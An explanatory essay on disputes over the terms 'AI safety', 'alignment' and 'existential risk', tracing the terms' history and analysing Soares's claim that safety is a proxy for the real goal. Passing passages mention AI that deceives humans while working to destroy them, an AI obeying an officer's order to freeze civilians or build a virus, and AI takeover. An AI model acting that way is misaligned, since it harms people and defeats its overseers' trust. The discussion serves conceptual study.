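# Critiques of the label "AI safety" and the changing meaning of "alignment"

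## What do "AI safety", "alignment" and "existential risk" mean, and why dispute the names?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. AI alignment, which overlaps with it, is the effort to build AI systems that have, or act on, the goals they should have. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. People who work on the dangers of advanced AI use all three terms constantly, but disagree about how much the terms cover, which of them fits their own work, and whether choosing a bad term does harm. In October 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation where much of the early vocabulary arose, argued against the term "AI safety" and objected to being called an AI safety researcher.

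### Safety, broad and narrow

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) uses the term "Safety Conception" for the broad reading of "AI safety", on which a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. This includes both a study of racial bias in hiring software and a theory of how a superhuman machine might slip out of human control. It leaves out some ethical work on AI, since most research on who may legitimately hold power, or on how AI could help people flourish, does not aim to reduce a harm.

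Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the narrower use of "AI safety" the "Catastrophic Conception", in which the field deals only or mainly with catastrophes that future systems might cause. They suspect that many researchers would accept the broad definition if shown it, but would still talk and act as though the narrow one were true. Their evidence is a set of definitions and mission statements that they selected themselves, so it shows that the narrow use exists in prominent places but not how common it is. One of their examples, the Wikipedia article on AI safety, combines both uses by starting with harmful consequences of every kind and then singling out existential risk as the field's particular concern.

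Official usage also varies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) broadly defines a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, but the 2026 edition kept the title and dropped these topics to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AISI, 2026), a government-backed list, ranges from evaluating individual systems to the risk of losing control of them.

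### Existential risk and existential safety

The narrow reading usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. Bengio and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The fear is that such a system, or the people who direct it, could do irreversible damage.

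The standard definition of existential risk appears in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023). An existential catastrophe is one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, with extinction the obvious example, and existential risk is the risk of such a catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) surveys the candidate definitions and finds the notion not completely clear. For example, an event could be judged by how history turned out or by the prospects at the time. Suppose a war leaves a few thousand survivors whose descendants, against the odds, rebuild everything. That war may count as an existential catastrophe if judged by the prospects at the time, but not if judged by the result. Greaves also asks whether an existential catastrophe is a loss of potential or of expected value, and whose probabilities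 should be used to calculate expected value.

AI existential safety, or AI x-safety, covers all work, technical or not, that lowers existential risk from AI. Andrew Critch, in a 2020 overview of AI research areas, defines it as preventing AI technology from posing risks at least comparable to human extinction in moral significance. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the subject, uses the same definition. Critch considers existential safety an extreme special case of AI safety, which also covers self-driving cars. He accepts that uniting people under the broader term may help build coalitions, but warns against assuming that everyone who hears "AI safety" will take it to mean "existential safety".

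### Alignment with whom, and in what sense

"Alignment" is harder to define because it depends on what the system is supposed to be aligned with. The narrowest common definition comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) calls a system aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, he gave this sense its usual name, intent alignment.

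Christiano's definition concerns only motive. His model is a human assistant who is trying their best to do what their employer wants. If the assistant buys apples in the belief that the employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges, the assistant is still aligned. So is an assistant who misunderstands an instruction or fails to foresee a nasty side effect. Better knowledge would make these assistants more useful, but not more aligned. Christiano admits that the definition is very imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a trained machine, and he thinks "what the operator wants" is an even bigger problem.

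Critch adds a distinction between trying and succeeding. An AI has what he calls impact alignment if it succeeds in doing what a person or institution wants, so the standard is still somebody's wishes.

Value alignment goes beyond carrying out instructions and requires an AI to act in accordance with the values of a person or of humanity. The difference matters most for a system that acts on its own initiative. David Krueger, a researcher who works on existential risk, explains in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that if an owner hands control to an AI whose values differ somewhat from their own, it might do things the owner dislikes, and the owner might not get control back. How closely the values have to match is an open question.

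Outcome alignment is the broadest sense of "alignment". A system is outcome-aligned if its effects on the world are good, regardless of what it was trying to do or who gave the order.

Bengio and colleagues avoid choosing among these. In their glossary, a system is aligned if it tends to apply its abilities in ways that fit what people intend or value, or the norms they hold. Which people count varies with the setting: they may be the system's developers or users, a particular community, or all of society. This fairly describes how people use the word, but it also means that one person can call a system aligned and another can call it misaligned without either being wrong.

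### The obedient AI

Suppose an army officer orders a very capable AI system to cut off an enemy city's electricity in midwinter and keep it off. The system understands the order, checks a detail with the officer, and carries it out. Thousands of civilians freeze as a result. Or suppose the officer orders it to make a virus that could wipe out humanity, and it obeys just as faithfully.

| Test | Blackout | Virus |
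|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment with the officer | Passes | Passes |
| Value alignment with the officer | Passes, if the officer really holds the values behind the order | The same |
| Value alignment with humanity | Fails | Fails |
| Outcome alignment | Fails | Fails |
| Safety, where only unintended harm counts | Passes | Passes |
| Safety, where misuse counts too | Fails | Fails |
| AI existential safety | Hardly at stake | Fails |

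The two rows on plain "safety" are the odd ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote an influential 2016 research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which concerned unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. Neither order fits that description, because the officer intended the harm and the design worked. The definition that Bengio and colleagues use includes malicious misuse, so under it the system is plainly unsafe. Someone who reserves "AI safety" for catastrophes would readily treat the virus as a safety problem, but might exclude the blackout as an ordinary atrocity committed with new technology.

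To fix this, the developer could train the system to refuse such orders, which would make it safer but less intent-aligned with the officer. An engineer could call the change better alignment, with the developer or with society, while the officer could call it worse alignment, and both would be using the word correctly.

The forum post *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* splits alignment into two parts. "Aimability" is getting an AI to do what its creator, owner or user intends, good or bad. "Goalcraft" is working out which goals would lead to the best outcomes. The officer's system is an extreme case of aimability without goalcraft, but according to the post, almost all technical work called alignment is also about aimability.

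### Who is arguing

Researchers worried about extinction gave "AI safety" and "alignment" their narrower, more alarming senses, but they do not all fear the same thing. Quanta Magazine reported in December 2022 that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson jokingly divides believers in alignment into Orthodox and Reform branches. The Orthodox worry almost entirely about AI that deceives humans while it works to destroy them. The Reform branch, which includes Aaronson, worries at least as much about powerful AI that obeys bad people, and expects that danger to come sooner.

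Other researchers, often under the heading of AI ethics, study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and misinformation. Some of them resent the attention that extinction gets. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records the complaint that talk of a superintelligent uprising distracts from present dangers. Only one speaker in the study's material makes this complaint, so the study doesn't show how common the view is.

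*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) places AI safety within the older tradition of safety engineering for aircraft, medicines and computer security. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, nearly all from before November 2023, and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data rather than existential risk. The range of topics is partly a result of their search, which included "robust" and "align" as well as "safe", and left out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place.

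AI companies and governments also use these terms, and back them with money and law. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks in 2025. Governments sponsor reports and run institutes, and some have recently dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

These groups misread one another. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger imagines future historians being baffled by this. The safety people would like to be friends with both other groups, but the ethics people mistake them for accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and the accelerationists mistake them for ethicists.

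### What a name can change

Soares worries about extinction himself but objects to the label "AI safety". He argues that safety is only a proxy for the real goal, which is for things to go very well in the long run, and that people who adopt the label may end up pursuing the proxy. The label can also lead people to confuse building an AGI that can safely end the period in which someone could destroy humanity with a misaligned one with the far easier problem of building an AI that is harmless because it is useless. He uses "alignment" instead, but that word is drifting from its original meaning.

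All of this assumes that a label can change what people do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain how it could, drawing on the sociology of academic disciplines. The boundary of a field affects what its members read, whom they work with, how they judge research, and which of them count as experts when politicians want advice. These effects grow once journals, conferences and funding bodies form around the boundary. Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede that a concept harms nobody directly. Any harm would come later, through projects that go unfunded and experts who are not consulted. Their account is plausible, but it is based on other fields, and they do not measure these effects in AI safety.

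The evidence from AI itself is mostly anecdotal. A researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier. When Krueger joined Britain's AI safety institute as a founding research director, his fellow director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an AI existential safety researcher. People evidently use these words to decide whom to associate with, but it is much harder to tell whether they would have done different research under another name.

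Definitions have a more explicit role in funding. The Future of Life Institute, a grantmaker, defines AI existential safety research to include arguments that the existing lists of problems are misguided, as well as proposals for technical problems worth solving, so purely critical work can count.

A name can also put off people whose help the field needs. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who come to safety from another angle, mislead the public about what the field does, and provoke resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the predictions of doom. They want the label to cover more kinds of harm, while Soares wants one that refers to a good future instead of harm. A new name that satisfied one side could easily fail to satisfy the other.

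According to Krueger, many researchers who call an AI "pretty aligned" are referring only to intent alignment. A listener who takes "aligned" to mean value or outcome alignment will get a much more favorable impression of the AI than the researcher meant to give.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their views fell into two clusters, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. About 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet many did not know specific AI safety concepts, and the least concerned experts knew the fewest. Field concludes that communication should begin with clear concepts. Clearer terms may help, but the same correlation would appear if people who find the worry silly never bother to learn its vocabulary.

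Many researchers think that such disputes waste time. Speakers settle what a word means by using it, they say, and complaining won't hold a popular term to a private definition. Anyone who needs precision can add an adjective. Christiano doesn't mind who gets the word "alignment", as long as some term separates the problem he describes from others, such as understanding what humans want. Even Krueger, who wrote two essays on the subject, doubts that confusion over "AI safety" has harmed the discussion very much, though he thinks the confusion over "alignment" is worse. Adding an adjective is easy and probably a good remedy, provided that people do it, but they leave it out when they say "pretty aligned".

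## Where did the names come from, and did "alignment" ever have one meaning?

When Soares complains that "alignment" is drifting from its original meaning, he assumes it had one. Several people who chose the field's vocabulary have since argued publicly about what they meant. Their memories conflict, but they left enough dated documents to check most of their claims.

### "Friendly AI"

The oldest of the names is "Friendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI, in 2000. Burden and colleagues describe its mission as building safe advanced AI because such a system could do enormous good. In 2001 the institute defined Friendly AI as the study of how to make AI systems that plan and act in the real world beneficial to people and not harmful. That definition is about behaviour, so it would cover both a machine with excellent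 values and one with bad values that its builders had managed to restrain.

The solution Yudkowsky's circle had in mind, however, was about values. Under "coherent extrapolated volition", the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, combine the answers fairly, and act on the result. Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalls that "Friendliness" therefore made the whole problem sound like loading good values into a machine, when MIRI meant it to include all the technical work needed to make a powerful AI safe and possible to direct. MIRI wanted a more neutral word.

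A reader of Language Log, a linguistics blog, recalled that the terms "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI confused people because their meanings were some distance from the plain ones, and that Yudkowsky at some point switched to "aligned" and "unaligned". Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* accepts that the AI usage comes from Yudkowsky's circle, but notes that sociologists were using "aligning" in an almost exactly parallel way in 1976.

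### "AI safety"

In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, his 2026 history of the term, Krueger says that people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015. He describes this as an effort to make their work look legitimate by broadening it to include problems like self-driving car crashes. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues' 2016 agenda on accidents.

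In Krueger's view, the broader label partly succeeded but led to awkward terminology. People began to distinguish "short-term" from "long-term" safety, and they classed research on fairness and transparency as short-term along with crash prevention, although the two fields had almost nothing to do with each other. Krueger also disliked the assumption that existential risk must be far off.

Krueger was there, but he cites no document in which anyone admits to wanting legitimacy, and a researcher could have written about accidents because they found accidents interesting. His account of what happened next has better support. In his 2021 PhD thesis, he wrote that "AI safety" had until recently been the usual term for technical work on existential risk, and that "AI alignment" had overtaken it. He has since called "alignment" a rebranding that became necessary once "safety" was too diluted to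 be useful.

Russell and MIRI were already writing about alignment in late 2014, before the date Krueger gives for "AI safety". The dates therefore fit that story only if a word can be in use for some years before a community adopts it as its name.

### Late 2014

Bensinger says that in 2014 MIRI and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, were looking for a term to replace "the Friendly AI problem". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had just published *Superintelligence*, which used "the control problem", but neither MIRI nor Russell liked that term. Russell suggested "the alignment problem" in conversation, and both began to use it.

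Drafts of MIRI's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but used "aligned AI" by 20 November, though MIRI had used phrases like "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers" before the switch. Between those dates, on 14 November, Russell (2014) argued in *Of myths and moonshine* that the field should stop pursuing pure intelligence and build intelligence "provably aligned with human values".

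It is less clear who deserves the credit. Someone who later hosted an event with Russell asked him, and he said he had not coined the name. The researcher davidad points out in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* that a 2002 conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter was already about "value alignment". He thinks Russell may or may not have got the phrase there. Soares skimmed Bensinger's version of events and said it didn't quite match his own recollections.

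Russell and MIRI did not mean the same thing. In a passage of his essay reproduced by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, Russell says that the value alignment problem will need solving even for relatively unintelligent systems that work around people. He suggested that one possible method was a form of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what someone is trying to achieve by watching how they behave. In a piece for Edge, an online salon for scientists, he imagines a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances, without coming to want coffee itself.

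Undated slides by Russell list the obvious difficulties with this plan (people are irrational and weak-willed, and their values differ). They also give a reason for optimism: there is a vast amount of evidence about how humans behave. Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) presents "provably aligned" AI as Russell's goal for the whole field.

In its December 2014 agenda, MIRI called a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Bensinger says that Russell and MIRI had understood "Friendly AI" differently all along. Russell was thinking of giving an AI good goals and deference to humans, while MIRI was thinking of getting good results by any technical means, including limiting what the AI can do and "boxing" it, which means isolating it from the outside world. The disagreement over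 "alignment" is thus partly an older misunderstanding about "Friendly AI" that continued after the name changed.

### The Arbital page

Yudkowsky (2015) gives the broadest definition in *AI alignment*, a page on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. He defines AI alignment as the study of how to build sufficiently advanced AI so that running it "produces good outcomes in the real world", with "advanced" and "good" standing in for complicated ideas still under debate. Under this definition, the field includes everything related to the problem, even the debate over how fast an AI might gain capability after it passes some threshold. Russell's value alignment problem is the primary part of this larger field.

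Yudkowsky also objects to the other names. He says "control problem" can sound adversarial, as if the rocket already pointed in a bad direction and its builders had to wrestle with it. "AI safety", he argues, makes good outcomes sound like an extra. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety", because a bridge that falls down is just a bad bridge. Likewise, he thinks nobody should build an advanced AI first and then look for something to add that makes it turn out well. Russell had made the same point in his essay by comparing alignment to containment, which is simply part of nuclear fusion research.

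The bridge comparison is a good argument about engineering but a weaker one about names. Aviation has safety specialists with their own methods, yet aircraft designers still see preventing crashes as part of their job. If a separate name does encourage people to treat good outcomes as a separate subject, "AI alignment" has the same problem, since it also names a field apart from the rest of AI.

MIRI soon began using the word more narrowly than Yudkowsky had defined it. Bensinger explains that MIRI concluded from the rise of deep learning that nobody would have time to work out coherent extrapolated volition before powerful AI arrived, and that the new systems would be much harder to aim than Yudkowsky had expected in 2001. The urgent task was to get an AI to do one difficult thing without causing a disaster. MIRI's standard example was having an AI produce two strawberries identical down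 to the cellular level, with no strange or disruptive side effects. By July 2016, a new MIRI agenda used "aligned" as shorthand for aligned with the interests of the operators.

### Christiano narrows the word

Christiano adopted "alignment" late and without much enthusiasm. He had followed Bostrom in calling his subject the control problem, and had named his blog "AI Control". In 2017 Bensinger started an email thread with about a dozen people who often used such terms and proposed "AI alignment" as a synonym for Bostrom's control problem. Bensinger later clarified that he meant only what Bostrom calls the second principal-agent problem, the one between people and the AI they build, not the one among the people themselves. Christiano went along with the others and moved his blog to a new address.

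In April 2018 he published his narrow definition, under which only the AI's motive counts. He had previously used "the alignment problem" more broadly, for building systems that share human values, including the work of finding out what those values are. The new definition was also narrower than Bostrom's control problem, because locking an AI in a secure box may control it but doesn't align it.

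The word became popular just as its meaning became less certain. According to davidad, "AI alignment" caught on in 2018, when Rohin Shah used it for a newsletter in April and the Alignment Forum opened in July. Davidad traces nearly every current use of the term at least partly to MIRI, since Russell moved on to "provably beneficial AI" and then back to "control". This is one person's reconstruction, but it fits with how Christiano acquired the term.

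Wei Dai, a frequent writer on these forums, objected to the narrow definition almost at once. He worried that it left out problems he considered urgent, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs, and so implied that these problems mattered less. Christiano accepted part of this. He agreed that nobody should use a definition to decide which research has priority, and took back his remark that the broader definition included many less urgent problems.

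An example from the same period shows how much the two senses differ. Someone credibly threatens to blow up the world unless an AI hands over resources, and the AI gives in, although its owners would on reflection call that a mistake. One participant in the discussion classed this as an alignment failure without hesitation. Christiano didn't, because he thought people would face such threats whether or not they built AI, and that handling them probably had little to do with building an AI that won't kill everyone.

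Dai and Christiano nearly agreed on a pair of terms. Dai favoured Shah's suggestion of "motivation" for the narrow problem, which would leave "alignment" free for the broad one. Christiano replied that almost every existing use of "alignment" would then have to change to "motivation", so it made more sense to keep "alignment" for the narrow problem. He suggested "beneficial AI" for the broad one. Dai said this was the best option, leaving history aside, and that he would accept it if everyone could coordinate on the change. That coordination didn't happen, and five years later they were arguing about the terms again.

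### The dispute of 2023

In a forum post, Krueger asked people to reserve "AI alignment" for intent alignment and to stop using it to mean existential safety. His reasons were practical, and he said afterwards that he hadn't meant to start a historical debate. Dai replied that the term clearly had a broader, though not very precise, meaning when it first came into use. He thought Christiano had been the main cause of the confusion, probably without intending it. He said people should go back to the original definition, or say "AI x-safety" where they might be misunderstood.

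Dai supported this with three documents. The first was Yudkowsky's Arbital page. In the second, Christiano himself wrote that by AI alignment he meant "building AI systems which robustly advance human interests". In the third, a 2017 post that linked to Christiano's document, Vladimir Slepnev wrote that alignment deserved technical and philosophical work as well as strategic research on social, economic and political issues.

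Christiano at first thought that the Arbital page came well after his own use of the word. This was an easy mistake, because Arbital didn't display dates and the Internet Archive had no copy from before late 2017. Dai could offer only a screenshot of an edit from January 2017. Christiano then found that he had misread the date and conceded that Yudkowsky's usage came first. The page is dated 26 March 2015 and 27 January 2017. Some of its wording changed between versions, but an early version, which used the terms "value alignment theory" and "AI alignment theory", already defined the subject by its good outcomes.

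Christiano conceded less about the other documents. He asked why Dai had cited Slepnev's post, since it describes AI with goals aligned to those of humanity, which sounds like the narrow sense. But Slepnev's list of topics is broad, so the post gives each of them some support. Christiano's own sentence from 2017 is harder to reconcile with the narrow sense, because an AI that means well but blunders doesn't robustly advance anyone's interests.

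Christiano's best evidence was how people had used the word. MIRI's 2014 agenda defined alignment by the goals a system pursues. When Dai brought up a 2016 talk by Yudkowsky, Christiano went through the transcript and found that it first mentions alignment when describing a robot whose utility function, the measure of what it is trying to achieve, doesn't match ours. Every subproblem in the talk concerns giving an agent the right goals. Christiano said that virtually everything people discussed as alignment was also part of intent alignment, and that they had chosen the word because it suggests pointing an AI in a direction. Yudkowsky uses the same image on the Arbital page, right after his broad definition.

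Christiano also thinks the Arbital definition is extremely bad, whatever its age, because plenty of people believe their work helps AI produce good outcomes, and nearly all of them could say they work on alignment. All work on AI ethics would count if it helps future systems turn out well, and so would capabilities research if more capable systems are more likely to have good effects. Teaching an AI to be better at politics so that it doesn't accidentally start a war would also count, though Christiano doubts that many people at the time would have called that value alignment. He added that people who define the word this broadly can't complain about linguistic drift when others use it for whatever they like.

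This objection is mostly right. Yudkowsky's definition covers only sufficiently advanced systems, which excludes much ordinary engineering, but it doesn't exclude capabilities research on those systems. Whether a project belonged to the field would depend on whether it eventually did any good, and researchers disagree about which projects will.

Bensinger also defends the broad concept, but for different reasons from Dai. He says MIRI wanted researchers to focus on the result, so that they wouldn't neglect a useful technique just because it fell outside somebody's definition. But he had also told Christiano that he wanted a term that kept attention on system design, without pressure to debate bad actors or "garden-variety machine ethics and moral philosophy". Dai wants moral philosophy included, so he is defending the Arbital definition as written, while at least one person at MIRI was using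 the word more narrowly.

### Was there an original meaning?

"Alignment" had no single original meaning. Within about half a year of Russell's essay, it could refer to a household robot learning its owner's values, a superhuman system pursuing beneficial goals, or the whole project of making advanced AI turn out well. Dai is right that the broad definition came before the narrow one Christiano published in 2018, but Russell's usage and MIRI's agenda are older than both, and they concern what the AI values or aims at.

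The early history doesn't favour Christiano's exact definition either. A system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals" is not the same as one that tries to do what its operator wants. Christiano considers the two basically equivalent, because doing what the operator wants is one example of a beneficial goal. Dai replied that an operator who is wrong about what is good may want something harmful, and an AI that helps would then be aligned by Christiano's definition but not by MIRI's. Dai's argument is stronger, at least if "wants" has its everyday meaning. Christiano says he means an idealised kind of wanting, which would bring the two definitions much closer, but few readers would guess that from the word.

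All this evidence consists of passages that the two sides picked themselves. Nobody in the dispute counted how writers used the word between 2014 and 2018, and a count might show that one sense was much more common than the others. Until someone does that, the fairest description is probably one that Christiano gave in another discussion. He denied that one community had used the term purely and clearly until others corrupted it, and blamed a community that was bad at defining its terms and smuggled empirical claims into its definitions. *Don't call it AI alignment* quotes Bensinger admitting, more mildly, that "AI alignment" is a good but imperfect term, because it conflicts with both Russell's sense and Christiano's. Elsewhere Bensinger says that he has basically given up on getting everyone to use it uniformly. Dai later wrote that he seemed to have lost the argument for the broad definition.

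Soares can still complain that the meaning of "alignment" has changed, but he can't say that newcomers broke an agreed definition, because there wasn't one. Outside Russell's work, most early users did use the word to discuss the same subject, the goals and behaviour of machines much more capable than people. Developers of language models moved away from that subject when they began to use "alignment" for getting a chatbot to follow instructions.

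## Does the word "safety" replace the real goal with a proxy?

Soares's complaint about "safety" doesn't depend on the history of "alignment". When people introduce him as an AI safety researcher, he thinks they are taking one part of the problem, making an AGI safe, for the whole of it. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. The goal is for things to go great in the long run.
2. Safety is one part of that goal.
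3. The label "AI safety" leads people to treat the part as the whole.
4. So people should drop the label.

Soares states the third step only as a condition, writing that people should ditch the label *if* it causes them to confuse safety with the actual goal. He doesn't name anyone who chose worse research because of the word. The fourth step also needs a premise he leaves out, that some other label would do less damage.

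The second step is hard to deny, because a world could avoid every AI disaster and still be poor or cruel. Its importance depends on how much of the goal safety leaves out.

### Survival and flourishing

The philosopher William MacAskill puts numbers on this in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the first of a series of essays from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He separates two ways of improving the future. People can make it likelier that humanity survives the dangers of this century, or they can make the future better if it does. The expected value of the future is then roughly a product:

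expected value = S × F

S, for Surviving, is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe. F, for Flourishing, is how good we should expect the future to be if humanity avoids one, on a scale where 1 is the best feasible future.

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, derives the formula. The expected value of the future is the chance of survival (S) times the value of the future after survival, plus the chance of catastrophe times the value of the future after catastrophe. If the future after a catastrophe is worth about nothing, the second term drops out. This requires "catastrophe" to include more than death. MacAskill and Trammell count humanity as surviving unless something has all but guaranteed a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero value. A takeover by an AI that kept a few humans alive and did nothing else of worth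 would therefore count as a failure to survive, so S is very close to what the field calls existential safety.

MacAskill uses an example in which S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, which he says is close to his own view. The first two rows below use his numbers, and the other two vary them.

| | S | F | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Survival becomes certain | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
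| The future becomes three times as good | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Survival becomes likelier, but the future half as good | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

Soares's argument depends on the case in the bottom row, where humanity is much safer than at the start but the expected value of the future has fallen by about two fifths.

In MacAskill's comparison, eliminating all risk of catastrophe would add 2 percent of the value of the best feasible future, while making the future as good as possible if we survive would add 72 percent, or 36 times as much. Raising F, the value of the future if we survive, from 10 to 12.5 percent of the best feasible would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

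These ratios depend heavily on the inputs. Across the range of estimates MacAskill and Trammell consider reasonable, the second problem is from 1.9 to 9,801 times as large as the first. The inputs also determine how much harm the proxy can do. If S starts at 0.8, certain survival multiplies the value of the future by only 1.25, so a safety measure that reduced F by more than a fifth would do net harm even if it made survival certain. But for someone who puts S at 0.1 and F at 0.9, the value of the future starts at 0.09. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.9, while perfecting the future would raise it only to 0.1, so confusing safety with the real goal would do almost no harm.

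Soares is much closer to the second person. In 2022 he expected misaligned AGI to destroy humanity, and he thought a superintelligence directed at humanity's idealised preferences would guarantee a future with at least 95 percent of its potential value. His argument about the proxy is therefore weaker under his own estimates than under MacAskill's.

MacAskill and Trammell add a subtler reason to distrust S. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 percent and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 percent and a 38 percent risk. The average F is 10 percent. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 percent chance that they saved the badly run world, because the catastrophe was 19 times as likely there. The expected F is then 1.9 percent, so the rescue achieved about a fifth of what the 10 percent average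 suggested.

The opposite correlation is also possible. If computers turn out to be capable, in principle, of doing far more with each operation than they do now, an AI takeover becomes more likely, but the future could also be more valuable. MacAskill and Trammell find this argument less convincing, though they call the matter debatable.

### When the proxy comes apart from the goal

The general hazard is called Goodhart's law. Once people aim at a measure, it stops being a reliable guide to what they wanted. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, describes four mechanisms behind it. In the regressional kind, the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone gets very tall players but probably not the best ones. In the extremal kind, hard optimisation leads to unusual situations where the old correlation no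 longer holds. In the causal kind, raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal because the proxy never caused the goal. In the adversarial kind, other people game the proxy.

Safety looks most like the extremal kind. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour, or making it harder to steal, makes survival more likely and probably improves the future too. These two goals conflict when people pursue safety much further than that.

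Two papers analyze mathematically when raising a proxy harms the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a "benign" case in which, as the proxy rises, it becomes less and less informative about the goal, but the goal still reaches its maximum. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the result depends on whether the goal or the discrepancy between goal and proxy has the heavier tail, meaning which of them takes extreme values more often. If the goal does, raising the proxy keeps helping. As the discrepancy's tail gets heavier, raising the proxy further becomes useless and then harms the goal.

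The two-factor model fits this scheme if one takes logarithms, because log(S × F) is log S + log F. The discrepancy between safety and the goal is then the quality of the future. S can't go above 1, but a sufficiently bad policy could cut F to almost nothing, so the harmful case is at least possible. However, nobody has estimated the relevant distributions, and these results concern scores under extreme optimisation pressure, which is much stronger than the pressure exerted by the name of a research field.

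Permanent surveillance is the simplest concrete example of a conflict between safety and the real goal. A government could prevent dangerous AI by watching every computer and programmer forever. But this would also stop anyone from building beneficial AI, and it would give whoever ran the surveillance enormous power over everyone else.

Never building advanced AI would also be safe, but Soares thinks it would be a terrible loss, because what becomes of the universe's resources depends on how much thought goes into using them and how good that thought is. He says humanity must build superintelligence eventually. Someone content with a peaceful and prosperous Earth might not see a loss, so this example works only for people who already share some of his ambitions.

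The most troubling conflict involves AI that works properly. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of work by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, explains how AGI could make a political arrangement permanent. A digital enforcer could copy itself, store backups in many places, and reload the original version to check that its goals hadn't changed. If the people who wrote its constitution had poor values, it would preserve those values. The lock-in could start small. A dictator might use ten years in power to secure another twenty, and get AGI before those ran out. The decisions at stake include what values to give early AI systems, what rights digital beings should have, and who gets the resources beyond Earth.

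A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can, read Soares's post and had trouble thinking of any such conflicts. The commenter took safety to mean being reasonably sure of preventing harm from the AI systems that people are likely to build, and thought that achieving this would make a great future much easier to reach. They then thought of one exception, permanent surveillance, and someone else suggested economic stagnation.

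Several participants in a later debate on the same forum made similar points. In *jackva's quick takes*, jackva said that few interventions predictably help with survival alone or with the quality of the future alone. In the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, another participant could think of activities that improve the future without doing much for survival, but thought those activities had less leverage than work that does both.

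They are probably right about most current work, but the exceptions are extreme and some would be irreversible. A proxy that leads to the right choice in a thousand ordinary decisions could still do more harm than good if it leads to the wrong choice about a permanent world order.

### Maxipok

Some people deliberately put safety first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule he called "maxipok", under which anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He recognises that an OK outcome may not be the best one and calls maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, so he doesn't confuse avoiding catastrophe with the whole goal. He thinks it is a good proxy for that goal, at least to the extent that likely futures divide into very good ones and very bad ones.

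In *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and argue against it. They imagine that terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1 percent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would eliminate that risk, but would lock in authoritarian control and make all future civilisation 5 percent less valuable. Maxipok favours the world government, although it is the worse choice.

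MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people avoid it, with b for the baseline and x for the action:

change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first term is the action's existential impact and the second is its trajectory impact. If K is 1 without the world government, the first term is +0.01 and the second is −0.05, for a net loss of 0.04. Someone following maxipok looks only at the first term. For the bottom row of the table above, the two terms are +0.015 and −0.0475.

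MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for dichotomy, which would make the second term negligible. One is that any reasonably good civilisation might drift towards the best one. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid finding out.

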